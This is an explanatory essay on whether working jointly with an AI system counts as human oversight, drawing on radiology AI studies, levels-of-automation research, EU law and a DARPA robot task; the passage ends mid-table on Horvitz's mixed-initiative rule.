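# Human-machine collaboration as a form of human oversight

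## Three roles for a person who works with a machine

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and intervene in it to reduce the risks of its use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer version of this definition and adds that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems.

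The definition does not specify how the person and the machine divide the work. In review, the person judges the machine's finished output and accepts, changes or rejects it. In supervision, the person sets goals, watches the machine work and steps in when something goes wrong. In joint work, which many authors call collaboration or teaming, the person and the machine both contribute to the same task, and who does what can change as they work. Researchers disagree on whether someone who shares the work in this way oversees it.

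### One head scan, handled three ways

A 45-year-old man in Moscow broke a bone in his forearm in an alcohol-related fall and had a computed tomography (CT) scan of his head, a series of X-ray slices through the brain. The scan showed a small epidural haemorrhage, which is blood between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. An AI service found and outlined the blood. The radiologist, who could have opened the AI's result, did not report the haemorrhage. The case comes from *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3,409 head scans from 67 Moscow medical organisations where three commercial AI services ran alongside ordinary clinical work.

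In review, the radiologist judges the software's result after the software has finished. One of the Moscow services takes 30 to 60 seconds and returns the original images with the suspect area marked, plus a short report with a probability of bleeding. The radiologist compares the mark with the slices and decides whether it is correct. If she redoes the whole reading, she will need about as long as for an ordinary one, for which Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite averages of 8 minutes 25 seconds for a scan without pathology and 13 to 14 minutes for one with bleeding. If she looks only at the marked area, she will be quicker but will not find what the software left unmarked, and in Moscow the software missed 45 of 1,101 bleeds. In the man's case review was optional. The study recommends making it compulsory for every scan that the AI marks as positive, perhaps at the end of the shift to avoid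 interrupting the radiologist.

Under supervision, the man's scan is one of many in a queue. The software checks every head scan and moves those with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologists' list. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) identified 19 commercial tools for brain haemorrhage and found that they focus on detection and triage, which means sorting by urgency. The supervising radiologist decides beforehand what counts as urgent, watches the queue and steps in if, say, the flags suddenly stop. She may never open the man's scan, but she is in a position to notice patterns across many scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of emergency scans, reports that the AI result arrived about 59 minutes before the radiologist's. It also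 reports that the AI performed somewhat worse on night shifts, which nobody could learn from one patient. The benefit of sorting is also uneven. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, radiologists opened flagged scans of inpatients and outpatients sooner, but the gain was not statistically significant for emergency patients such as the man with the broken arm.

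Joint work on the same scan would need another kind of software. The review by Weissflog and colleagues does not list conversation as a function of any of its 19 tools, so this example is invented. The radiologist begins reading the scan immediately. She types that the patient fell on his right side and asks the system to find anything unusually dense along the right half of the skull. The system returns two spots. She dismisses the lower one as a distortion caused by bone and asks for the volume of the upper one. The system computes it and displays an older scan without the spot. She drafts the report, and the system compares the draft with the images and highlights a slice that the draft does not cover. The finding depends on both her knowledge of the fall and the system's search, and she and the system have taken turns leading the work.

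| | Review | Supervision | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person enters | After the software has finished with the scan | Before the run, to set goals, and again when something goes wrong | At the start, and repeatedly until the report is done |
| What the person sees | Marked images, a probability of bleeding, the original slices | A queue with flags and alarms; few single scans | The slices, partial results, replies to questions |
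| What the person produces | A verdict on the output | Settings, and now and then an interruption or a takeover | Part of the finding and part of the report |
| Time for each case | From a glance to a full reading of 8 to 14 minutes | Seconds or nothing; the time goes into the whole stream | A full reading plus the exchange with the system |
| How the role typically fails | The person accepts a wrong mark or ignores a right one | The person notices trouble late and no longer understands the situation | An early mistake enters the shared draft and nobody looks at it afresh |

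One person can hold more than one of these roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its errors and reports recurring ones to the people who maintain it, which makes her both a user and an overseer of the tool.

Reliance is acting on a machine's output. It is appropriate when the person follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when the person has, or could get, better evidence that contradicts it.

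It is hard to tell from results alone which of these has occurred. In 305 of the Moscow scans, the AI reported a bleed and the radiologist did not. The counts in the study imply that the radiologist was right in 293 of them and wrong in 12. This could be the opposite of automation bias, with radiologists rejecting every false alarm and also 12 correct ones, but the counts would be the same if they had never opened the AI's images. Khoruzhaya and colleagues write that in the 12 cases the radiologists did not use the AI's results, for reasons unknown. The experts who determined what each scan contained had also seen both the AI's result and the first radiologist's conclusion, which may have influenced their judgement. The figures therefore measure how accurate the radiologists were when AI was available, but not how much they relied on it.

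### Supervision, and a scale that fits it

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five steps, which *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, *AI and Ethics*, 2024) sets out in order. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors the automatic run, intervenes and learns from the experience. Intervening means taking over once the computer has reached its goal, or interrupting it in an emergency to give it a new goal. For the head scans, the supervisor could choose the probability above which a scan moves up the queue, enter it in the software, watch the queue, switch the sorting off if it goes wrong and set a better threshold the following month. In Sheridan's strict definition, the human intermittently gives commands and receives feedback while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and acting. The relation is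 modelled on a human supervisor with subordinates.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked divisions of labour between human and computer on a ten-level scale. At level 1, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to implement. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. At level 10, the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and informs the human only if it decides the human should know. Compulsory review of the man's scan would be near level 5, and automatic sorting of the queue somewhat higher.

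Joint work doesn't fit well on this scale. When the radiologist tells the software which side the patient fell on and it finds two spots there, her part goes beyond approving an action because she guided the search, and the software has done more than carry out her plan. On the scale, a larger role for the computer always means a smaller one for the human, but here each contribution made the other more useful. From level 2 to level 6, the computer supplies options or actions and the human decides what to do with them, and there is no level for a human draft that the computer checks. Any level assigned to joint work would also change with every exchange.

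Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have argued over this for two decades. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of the research by the National Academies, reports the objection that such scales assume a fixed division of work and treat humans and machines as substitutes for each other. It also reports David Kaber and Mica Endsley's reply that levels can shift during a task and that a scale gives a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". Their reply addresses the objection about a fixed division of work but is weaker on joint work, because a level that shifts every half minute still records only how much the human has handed over and leaves out what either side added. According to Tsamados and colleagues, Sheridan himself later called the scale a rudimentary idea, meant for thinking about machine behaviour and human roles and never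 as a guideline.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Debates about autonomous weapons produced a coarser vocabulary. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. A radiologist who signs every report is in the loop, and one who watches the sorted queue is on it. Tsamados and colleagues warn that machine-learning researchers also say "human in the loop" when they mean people whose feedback improves a model, so the phrase is ambiguous on its own. The three terms describe whether the machine must wait for a person, but not who worked out the answer.

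A person on the loop needs situation awareness, which is a current understanding of what is happening in the task and what will happen next. People who only watch tend to lose it, and then they notice faults late and respond slowly or wrongly. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies give three groups of causes. People are poor at monitoring for long periods and come to trust a system that has worked well; the system gives them little information about what it is doing; and they engage less with a task when they do less of it. Organisations also often automate a task so that staff can do other work at the same time, and that work draws their attention away from monitoring.

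Suppose that the supervising radiologist has read no scans since midnight and learns at three in the morning that the sorting has gone wrong. She has to find out when it went wrong and which patients it affected before she can start on the scans. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* described jobs that combined very high levels of responsibility with "very little to do". Tsamados and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of the Rio–Paris flight 447, in which operators could neither assess the cause of the failure nor see how to resolve it. They also cite a US Army finding that operators of the Patriot missile system commonly lost awareness of the aircraft tracks they were meant to follow, though missing training standards and unclear procedures also contributed. Better machines do not solve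 this problem and may make it worse, which is one of what Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. More automation helps the human and machine together while all is well, but it can leave them worse off when it fails.

The National Academies note that greater transparency of the system helps a person keep their grasp of the task only once they are looking. Intermediate levels of automation give people better awareness than full automation, though generally not enough to overcome the problem. Tsamados and colleagues trace the loss of awareness to a lack of regular engagement with each task. If they are right, joint work has an advantage, because a radiologist who has been reading the slices all along already knows the case when the software errs. That expectation is reasonable, but experiments with levels of automation support it only indirectly, since they varied how much of a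 task the machine took over, not whether the person and the machine worked back and forth.

### From symbiosis to teaming

The hope for a closer partnership is older than the ten levels. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and people and computers to make decisions together without depending rigidly on programs written in advance. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became a pioneer of interactive computing, saw delay as the obstacle. He gave the example of directing a battle when you formulate the problem today, see a programmer tomorrow, and wait until next week for the computer to spend 5 minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds calculating the answer. His partnership still had a settled division of labour, in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate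 the results, and machines would do the "routinizable work" that prepares the way for insight.

Language-model systems that converse with their users have removed most of that delay and the need for a programmer. They are built on foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and users can apply to many different tasks. Tsamados and colleagues observe that written prompts have become the main way to direct these systems, so people intervene regularly while the system is in use, and the quality of the result depends heavily on how well a person prompts, verifies and corrects. The machine does more by itself than older automation did but also requires more from the human, so Sheridan's supervisor is a poor model for the person's role. However, Gaube and colleagues draw attention to agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps. A person who starts one and waits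 is again acting as a supervisor.

Many authors speak of teaming whenever a human and a machine interact, so Tsamados and colleagues propose a stricter definition. They call an arrangement teaming only if tasks and roles are allocated dynamically, adapting to the agents rather than following a fixed plan, and the agents' collaboration produces the team's output. The machine must therefore have some autonomy, which they think systems based on foundation models have.

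The Moscow arrangement does not qualify because its roles were fixed. The software processed every scan and the radiologist wrote every report, in the same order each time, and the radiologist could leave the software's result unopened. The invented exchange about the man's scan seems to qualify, because the search, the measurement and the checking moved between the two and neither could have produced the same report alone. Conversation is not enough by itself, because if a person only asks and judges and a chat assistant only answers, their roles are as fixed as those in Moscow. Research on teaming has so far rarely involved hospitals or other workplaces. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of which were laboratory simulations of command posts and emergency rescue or other cooperative computer games.

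## Whether working with a machine counts as overseeing it

Tsamados and colleagues think people control today's AI systems better by working with them than by supervising them. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a separate role, in which someone monitors the work and intervenes in it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about influence over what a system does and the second is mainly about who checks it. Someone who works with a machine can have a lot of influence over what it does and still be bad at checking it.

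### The case for control through joint work

Tsamados and colleagues define human control of a system in use as the decisions and actions operators take to keep it effective, meaning that it performs well, is safe and ethical, and complies with the law. They give five reasons a supervisor will struggle to do this with a system based on a foundation model.

The system processes data too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow it in time to correct it. It cannot reliably identify the tasks that are beyond it, so the supervisor does not know when to step in. Its behaviour is not deterministic, meaning the same input can lead to different outputs, so she has no firm picture of normal behaviour to help her spot an anomaly. A display detailed enough to show what the system is doing would overwhelm her. As the system does more by itself, people feel less responsible for what happens,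 and their monitoring gets worse.

Some of these reasons count against joint work as well. A partner cannot look inside the model either, and a radiologist who asks a system to search the right half of a skull is no better able than a supervisor to tell that it searched badly. Tsamados and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that, of the things teaming requires, a shared understanding of the task and of each other's limits is arguably the hardest to achieve with foundation models, which are difficult to interpret and predict. The arguments from speed and from lost agency do favour joint work, at least when the exchange goes step by step, because the system then waits for the partner's next contribution and she has something to do throughout.

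Tsamados and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of control. Negative control means intervening to correct the system when something goes wrong. Positive control means contributing to the system's behaviour throughout the task, both to use its abilities and to keep it on course. A radiologist exercises negative control when she deletes a false mark from the Moscow patient's head scan, and positive control when she tells the system at the outset that he fell on his right side, which may prevent some false marks. Tsamados and colleagues think negative control was enough for older, less autonomous systems, but that foundation models require positive control too.

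A person with positive control influences the result but may not check it. The radiologist could steer the search well and then accept whatever it returned. To oversee the system as Gaube and colleagues define oversight, she would also have to monitor it and intervene to reduce risk.

Tsamados and colleagues admit that the evidence for their proposal is thin. Research on teaming mostly studies how a person and a machine can perform a task better together, and human control is not a central topic. Most of its laboratory simulations were short, so they provide little evidence of how a team develops over months at work. Researchers also lack clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully and ethically. This gap is serious because lawful and ethical behaviour can conflict with performance. For example, an operator who suspects that a system treats people unfairly may have to stop it. Tsamados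 and colleagues present teaming as a hypothesis that assumes AI research will stay centred on foundation models. They write that supervision might again become the main approach if developers turned to more predictable and explainable systems.

### The case for a separate role

Gaube and colleagues divide the use of an AI system into two layers. The task layer contains the task, the system, the people who do the task with it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor all of this and intervene in it, with their own tools and rules. In one of their examples, the detection of haemorrhage on head CT scans, the task layer includes the radiologists and emergency clinicians who use the tool. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for drift (a change in the system's performance over time). Under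 this division, a radiologist who works on a scan with the system is doing the task, and others oversee it.

However, they split the oversight layer into three types. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight deals with legal and contractual duties. Their example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report for a specific patient. She is hard to distinguish from the radiologist in the task layer, who also looks at the tool's output and decides how to interpret it.

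Gaube and colleagues answer that the layers contain roles, not individuals, so their radiologist can be both user and overseer. In an appendix on air traffic control, they go further and describe oversight as "woven into the ongoing work" of the controllers. Each decision by a controller to accept or override an AI suggestion counts as oversight. If this is true of controllers, it is hard to deny that it is also true of a human partner who accepts some of the machine's suggestions and dismisses others. An overseer then differs from a user only in that her organisation must assign her to oversight and train her for it.

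*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a sharper line by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process would then produce no decision, she is in the loop and her role is constitutive. If the process would produce its decision anyway but she could prevent or change it, she is on the loop and her role is corrective. Baum and Laux hold that oversight is always corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor a process, and in a position to intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI.

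In the invented exchange about the man's scan, the system would have searched for nothing without the radiologist's request. Her role as a partner is therefore constitutive, and by this test it is not oversight. Baum and Laux also count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, so a radiologist who has to approve every AI report before it takes effect is not an overseer merely because she approves it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine supplies "no oversight at all". This claim is part of their account of the theory, which follows Baum and Laux, and their own study of eight university tutors did not test it. Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

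Baum and Laux acknowledge that the result also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The radiologist may stand outside the software's search for blood and correct it, but she is inside the process if it is defined as writing the report. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in a factory where people inspect the products of an automated line. The same inspectors can be described as overseers of the line or as components of a larger system. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision, though one that can affect how the firm runs the system.

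Manheim and Homewood also separate oversight from control. Control, for them, is operational: it takes place before or during use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them. By this distinction, a partner who steers the search and throws out a false finding is controlling the system, and overseeing it is a further activity. The distinction is not absolute, since they also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and intervenes.

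Differences in vocabulary explain a good part of the dispute. Tsamados and colleagues argue about control, and Manheim and Homewood criticise them for drawing no implications for oversight. One can accept that joint work gives a person better control and still want somebody to oversee the result. All of these definitions allow the human partner to be the overseer, and Baum and Laux themselves allow one person to hold both roles. Their example is a driver who has to set the car's destination and can also take over the steering if the automation fails. But the partner oversees the machine only when, in addition to doing her share of the work, she judges what the machine put into the shared draft and has the power to reject it.

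### Four conditions for doing it well

A human partner who holds the overseer's role may still perform it badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives from it four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet.

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only the appearance of this.
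- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep, or whose job is so dull that her mind wanders, may be unable to.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, and gives other interests no more than their due weight.

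Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues point out that the conditions help determine whether oversight is effective, but are less helpful in deciding whether an activity is oversight at all. So if joint work met the conditions, that would not settle whether it counts as oversight. The table applies the conditions to the head scan; its entries are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

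| | Review | Supervision | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change or reject the result for this patient, but not the search that led to it | She can change the threshold or stop the sorting for all patients, but seldom affects one patient in time | She can redirect the search and rewrite the report while the work is going on |
| Epistemic access | She has the slices and the result, but may see the result before she has formed a view | She sees patterns across many scans and knows little about any one of them | She knows the case closely, but the system has influenced where she looked |
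| Self-control | At risk when time is short or the software has been right for weeks | At risk during long, uneventful shifts | Easier to keep up, because the work needs her attention |
| Fitting intentions | At risk if her employer rewards speed | Good if overseeing is her main duty | At risk because an objection to the draft is also an objection to her own work |

Joint work meets the conditions of causal power over the single case and self-control well, but epistemic access and intentions are harder to secure. Sterz and colleagues describe an anchoring effect in which people who have seen a system's output notice mainly the information that agrees with it. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to conclude that the risk is high. One remedy is to show people the output only after they have made up their own minds. This is easy in review, where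 a radiologist can read the scan before she opens the AI's result. In joint work the system contributes from early on, so only a first reading made before the exchange starts could be free of its influence.

As for intentions, Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflict when the overseer also makes the decision. They imagine a manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates for interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. The radiologist's conflict is milder because both of her duties require a correct report. But she also wants to finish it, and reopening a draft she wrote with the system takes time and means admitting she may have been wrong.

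### Whether a partner can check work that is partly her own

These weaknesses lead to the main objection to treating a partner as an overseer, which is that a second look catches an error only if the person looking does not make the same error. In joint work the machine's results depend on what the person tells it, and her judgement depends on those results, so a single mistake can affect both. Suppose the ambulance crew wrote down the wrong side and the man had really fallen on his left. The radiologist tells the system to search the right half of the skull, it returns two spots there, and both spend the next minutes on that side while the blood is on the left. She then reviews the draft with the same false belief that shaped it. In the invented exchange the system also compares her draft with all the images, which might reveal the blood, but no human has yet checked the machine's work.

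Baum and Laux accept much of this objection. They write that when a process depends on a person's action, she is an actor within it. Her involvement makes her engaged and familiar with the work, but she may lose the critical distance that oversight requires, and she is exposed to conflicts of interest and automation bias. They also distinguish two ways of forming a judgement with a machine. In complementary work, she could in principle have reached the same judgement independently, whereas in hybrid work she could not, because the system's representations have become part of how she perceives or reasons. Their example of hybrid work is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. The radiologist's work is closer to complementary as long as she can read the slices without the system.

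Keeping a person out of the work does not guarantee independence either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care but takes no part in producing its alerts. Over time the system's predictions reshape her idea of what a patient in danger looks like, and she judges by that idea even when she overrides an alert. A reviewer who always sees the AI's mark first has a similar problem. The objection applies to all three roles, though it is strongest against joint work, where mutual influence is part of the method.

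The usual reply is that someone else can provide the independence. Baum and Laux recommend layered oversight when the front-line person must be both participant and overseer. A structurally independent overseer, who reviews patterns across many cases or compliance with the rules, then provides the distance the partner lacks. They add that designers should build in ways to reveal disagreement, such as comparing the partner's judgements with independent benchmarks. In the hospital, the senior radiologist might audit a sample of jointly written reports by comparing them with colleagues' readings made without the system.

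This would reveal a tendency, such as jointly written reports that too often miss bleeding on the side nobody asked about, but it would probably not help the man whose scan is on the screen tonight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that people who set objectives and review overall performance can cover many cases but notice harm to individuals late. A second radiologist who read every scan afresh would protect the individual patient, but this would require another full reading each time. Dividing the duty also has risks. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a danger that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

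Separate overseers can also lose touch with the work. For three months, Faas and colleagues followed tutors who read a chat assistant's conversations with statistics students afterwards and gave feedback on its answers. The tutors found the task repetitive and remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference. This was partly due to the set-up, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, but separate overseers are independent because of their distance from the work.

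Baum and Laux say that neither layering nor better design removes the tension. The reply shows that a hospital can use joint work responsibly if somebody else checks the results. It does not support the stronger claim that the partner's own involvement is sufficient oversight. She catches errors early in the case in front of her, but the other person has to provide the independent check.

### What European law requires

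Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to design them so that natural persons can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues, working from the text shortly before its formal adoption, list what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

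- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

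Nothing in this list rules out an overseer who works as the system's partner. The list describes abilities, and its item on automation bias expressly covers systems that advise a human decision-maker, so the drafters evidently expected some overseers to work closely with a system's output. A trained radiologist who can refuse a suggestion, end the exchange and finish the report alone could have every ability on the list. But she can only reverse output she can identify, and she may be unable to find the machine's part if the software merges its sentences with hers and keeps no record of who wrote what. Anomalies are also hard to spot from a single case, so the senior radiologist would be better placed to monitor for them.

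Having the abilities may not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective in individual cases. On Baum and Laux's reading, a partner would satisfy the article only in her corrective role, and only if her employer has prepared her to monitor the system and she is in a position to do so. A hospital that relied on her participation alone would be taking a legal risk.

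Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Baum and Laux observe that its wording concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, a condition that a person who clicks "approve" all day might satisfy. Lawyers therefore commonly require the human involvement to be meaningful, so a token approval does not count.

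Joint work meets this requirement more easily than review or supervision does. The human partner has shaped the decision from the start, and if she really weighed the case, the result is not solely automated. A supervisor who watches automatic decisions and rarely intervenes is less likely to satisfy Article 22, even if she would be an exemplary overseer under Article 14. The partner's involvement can still come too late. In the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. If a bank's software has already calculated a score that in practice determines whether a customer gets a loan, an employee who then works through the application with an AI assistant may have become involved only after the decision was made.

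## How the work is divided and coordinated

A human partner can reject the machine's contribution only if she can identify it and can still change it. That depends on how the two divide the work and keep each other informed. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes how a human operator and a simulated humanoid robot pick up a hose together, in enough detail to show where the task can go wrong.

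DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest to promote robots for disaster relief. Each team operated its robot remotely, and in one of three tasks the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. To encourage robots that needed little help, DARPA allowed 30 minutes for each run, imposed a network delay of at least half a second and limited the data a team could send. Johnson and colleagues' team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepted the penalty for sending more data and built a system in which the operator and robot worked together.

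### One hose, step by step

DARPA had set the goal, so it did not need to be negotiated, but the operator still had to convey it because the robot could not recognise a hose. The operator found the hose in the video and dragged a virtual hose onto the same spot in a three-dimensional model of the scene. This gave the robot's software the position and orientation it needed for planning. If the operator had misplaced the virtual hose, the robot would have walked to the wrong spot.

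The team had divided the work before the contest by rating how reliably the robot and the operator could each do every part of the task, and whether either could help the other. The robot handled balance alone while walking, because with a half-second delay the operator could contribute little. The operator identified the hose, because the team expected any recognition software they wrote to be less reliable. Both could position the hand for the grasp, though imperfectly, so the team built controls for both. Dividing work this way requires people who know what the machine does badly. If they overrate it, they give it a part it cannot do and build no way for the operator to help.

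To move an arm, the operator first moved a virtual copy of it on the screen. The copy turned green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it could not. The operator judged where the hand should go, and the software worked out the joint angles. The operator used the virtual arms for 99 per cent of arm commands in the five hose runs. The other 1 per cent set individual joints directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of the runs.

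The operator monitored the robot through live video and the model of the scene, which the robot's sensors kept up to date. When the robot grasped the hose from a table, its hand hid the hose from its own camera. The robot could not verify its own grip, and the operator could check it only by moving the viewpoint in the model to the right angle. The operator changed the viewpoint 34 times in an average run.

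A machine can also request help from a person. Johnson and colleagues took this idea from a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Terrence Fong, whose robot sent a picture of an obstacle to a handheld computer with a question such as "Can I drive through?" If the person did not answer in time, the robot made the decision, even though it had sent the question because it could not reliably determine whether the obstacle was passable.

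The hose team's original design failed at the handover. The team recorded the movements of a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. The operator could not check the grip or correct anything, and after "many frustrating failures" the team changed the script to run step by step and display each movement beforehand. The operator could then see an error coming but could only abort and write a new script. In the final version the operator could change, repeat or skip a step, which requires following the script closely enough to know what comes next. During the contest the team used an average of ten scripts per hose run, and only half of them ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts nine times per run to check on them and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time.

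A single model combined the operator's contribution with the robot's. As errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the image of the real one. The operator dragged it back 34 times in the five runs. Johnson and colleagues think that ignoring the drift could have made the task fail. Errors in a jointly written text are rarely so easy to see. If the radiologist in the earlier example has told the system the wrong side of the skull, the draft reads as smoothly as a correct one, and she has to go back to the slices to notice the mistake.

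The team won the contest with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is weak evidence that joint work helped, because the teams differed in many other ways. The history of the script is more informative, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's role grew. However, Johnson and colleagues give no failure counts for the earlier versions.

### What the two must know about each other

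Johnson and colleagues reduce the requirements of joint work to three design aims. Observability means each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and knowledge of the task, and can interpret what the other shows. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does through commands, suggestions or warnings. The original script met none of these aims. Step-by-step playback let the operator observe and predict the robot, and the final version also let the operator direct it.

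The designer should aim for enough of each, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Each form of help also creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way and then needs to be able to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a radiologist who lets a system search for bleeding now needs to know where it has searched.

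They also distinguish two kinds of dependence. Dependence is required when one partner cannot do the task without the other, as the robot could not find the hose without the operator. It is opportunistic when the task could be done without help but would go better with it, as when one person warns another to watch their step. They write that most robotics research deals with required dependence. The distinction matters for oversight because a human check is usually opportunistic. The robot could replay its script without anyone checking the grip, so the team could automate the check away and not notice the loss at first.

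Tsamados and colleagues approach the same problem in terms of control. They take four requirements from research on teaming, adapting a list that Dafoe and colleagues made for cooperative AI.

The partners need a shared representation of the task that covers their roles, their abilities and limits, the surroundings, and the bounds within which each should behave predictably. This helps with control because each partner can recognise when the other has left those bounds. A radiologist who knows that the system searched only the half of the skull she named will not assume that the other half is clear because it has no marks.

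The person and the machine need two-way communication about their own condition as well as the task. The machine should report a malfunction or low confidence, signal what it is about to do, and pass on what it has discovered. It also needs some sign of when the person is overloaded, or it cannot adjust. Both partners need these reports to step in at the right time.

Commitment means locking in an action so that the other partner can rely on it. Any departure from that action is then easy to notice and may reveal a fault or an attack. Commitment seems to conflict with the strict definition of teaming used by Tsamados and colleagues, which requires roles to adapt as the work goes on. They answer that partners commit where they need to, for example during a concerted effort in which too many changes would do harm. In the hose task, a script that displayed its next movement was a limited commitment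 of this kind, because the operator could hold the robot to it or revise it.

Conventions are habits and rules that the partners agree on in advance or develop by working together repeatedly. They shorten communication, so a person can intervene sooner. After many deployments, the team can also use them to decide which conditions should automatically restrict what the machine does. Tsamados and colleagues also expect an established team to be less prone to excessive trust, but this is doubtful. They report that people trust a system more the longer it has performed well, and an established team is likely to have worked with a system that has performed well for a long time.

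The four requirements cover two of Johnson and colleagues' three aims. A shared representation and good communication make a partner observable, and commitment and conventions make it predictable. None of the four covers the third aim, the power to redirect the machine, which is a surprising gap in a proposal about human control. The hose team's second script shows why this matters, because the operator could see what the robot would do next but could not correct it.

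### Who takes the initiative

Initiative is the power to start the next step by proposing, asking, interrupting or acting. If only the person has it, the machine contributes only what she thinks to request. A machine that can also take the initiative can help with things she has overlooked, but it can also distract her or do something she did not want.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a rule for when a machine should act without being asked. He developed it for LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The text classifier that produced the estimate was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

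The rule compares four outcomes. The user either wants the action or does not, and the machine either acts or waits. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

- acting: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)
- waiting: *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

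Let *B* be the gain from a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and *C* the cost of an unwanted one, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting and waiting are equally good when *p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *C*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The machine should act only if *p*, the probability that the action is wanted, is above a threshold. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90 per cent.

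Suppose a system working with the radiologist could open the patient's older scan without being told to. The utilities in this table are invented, and the middle row adds the option of asking her.

| | She wants the older scan | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| The system opens it | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The system asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The system does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

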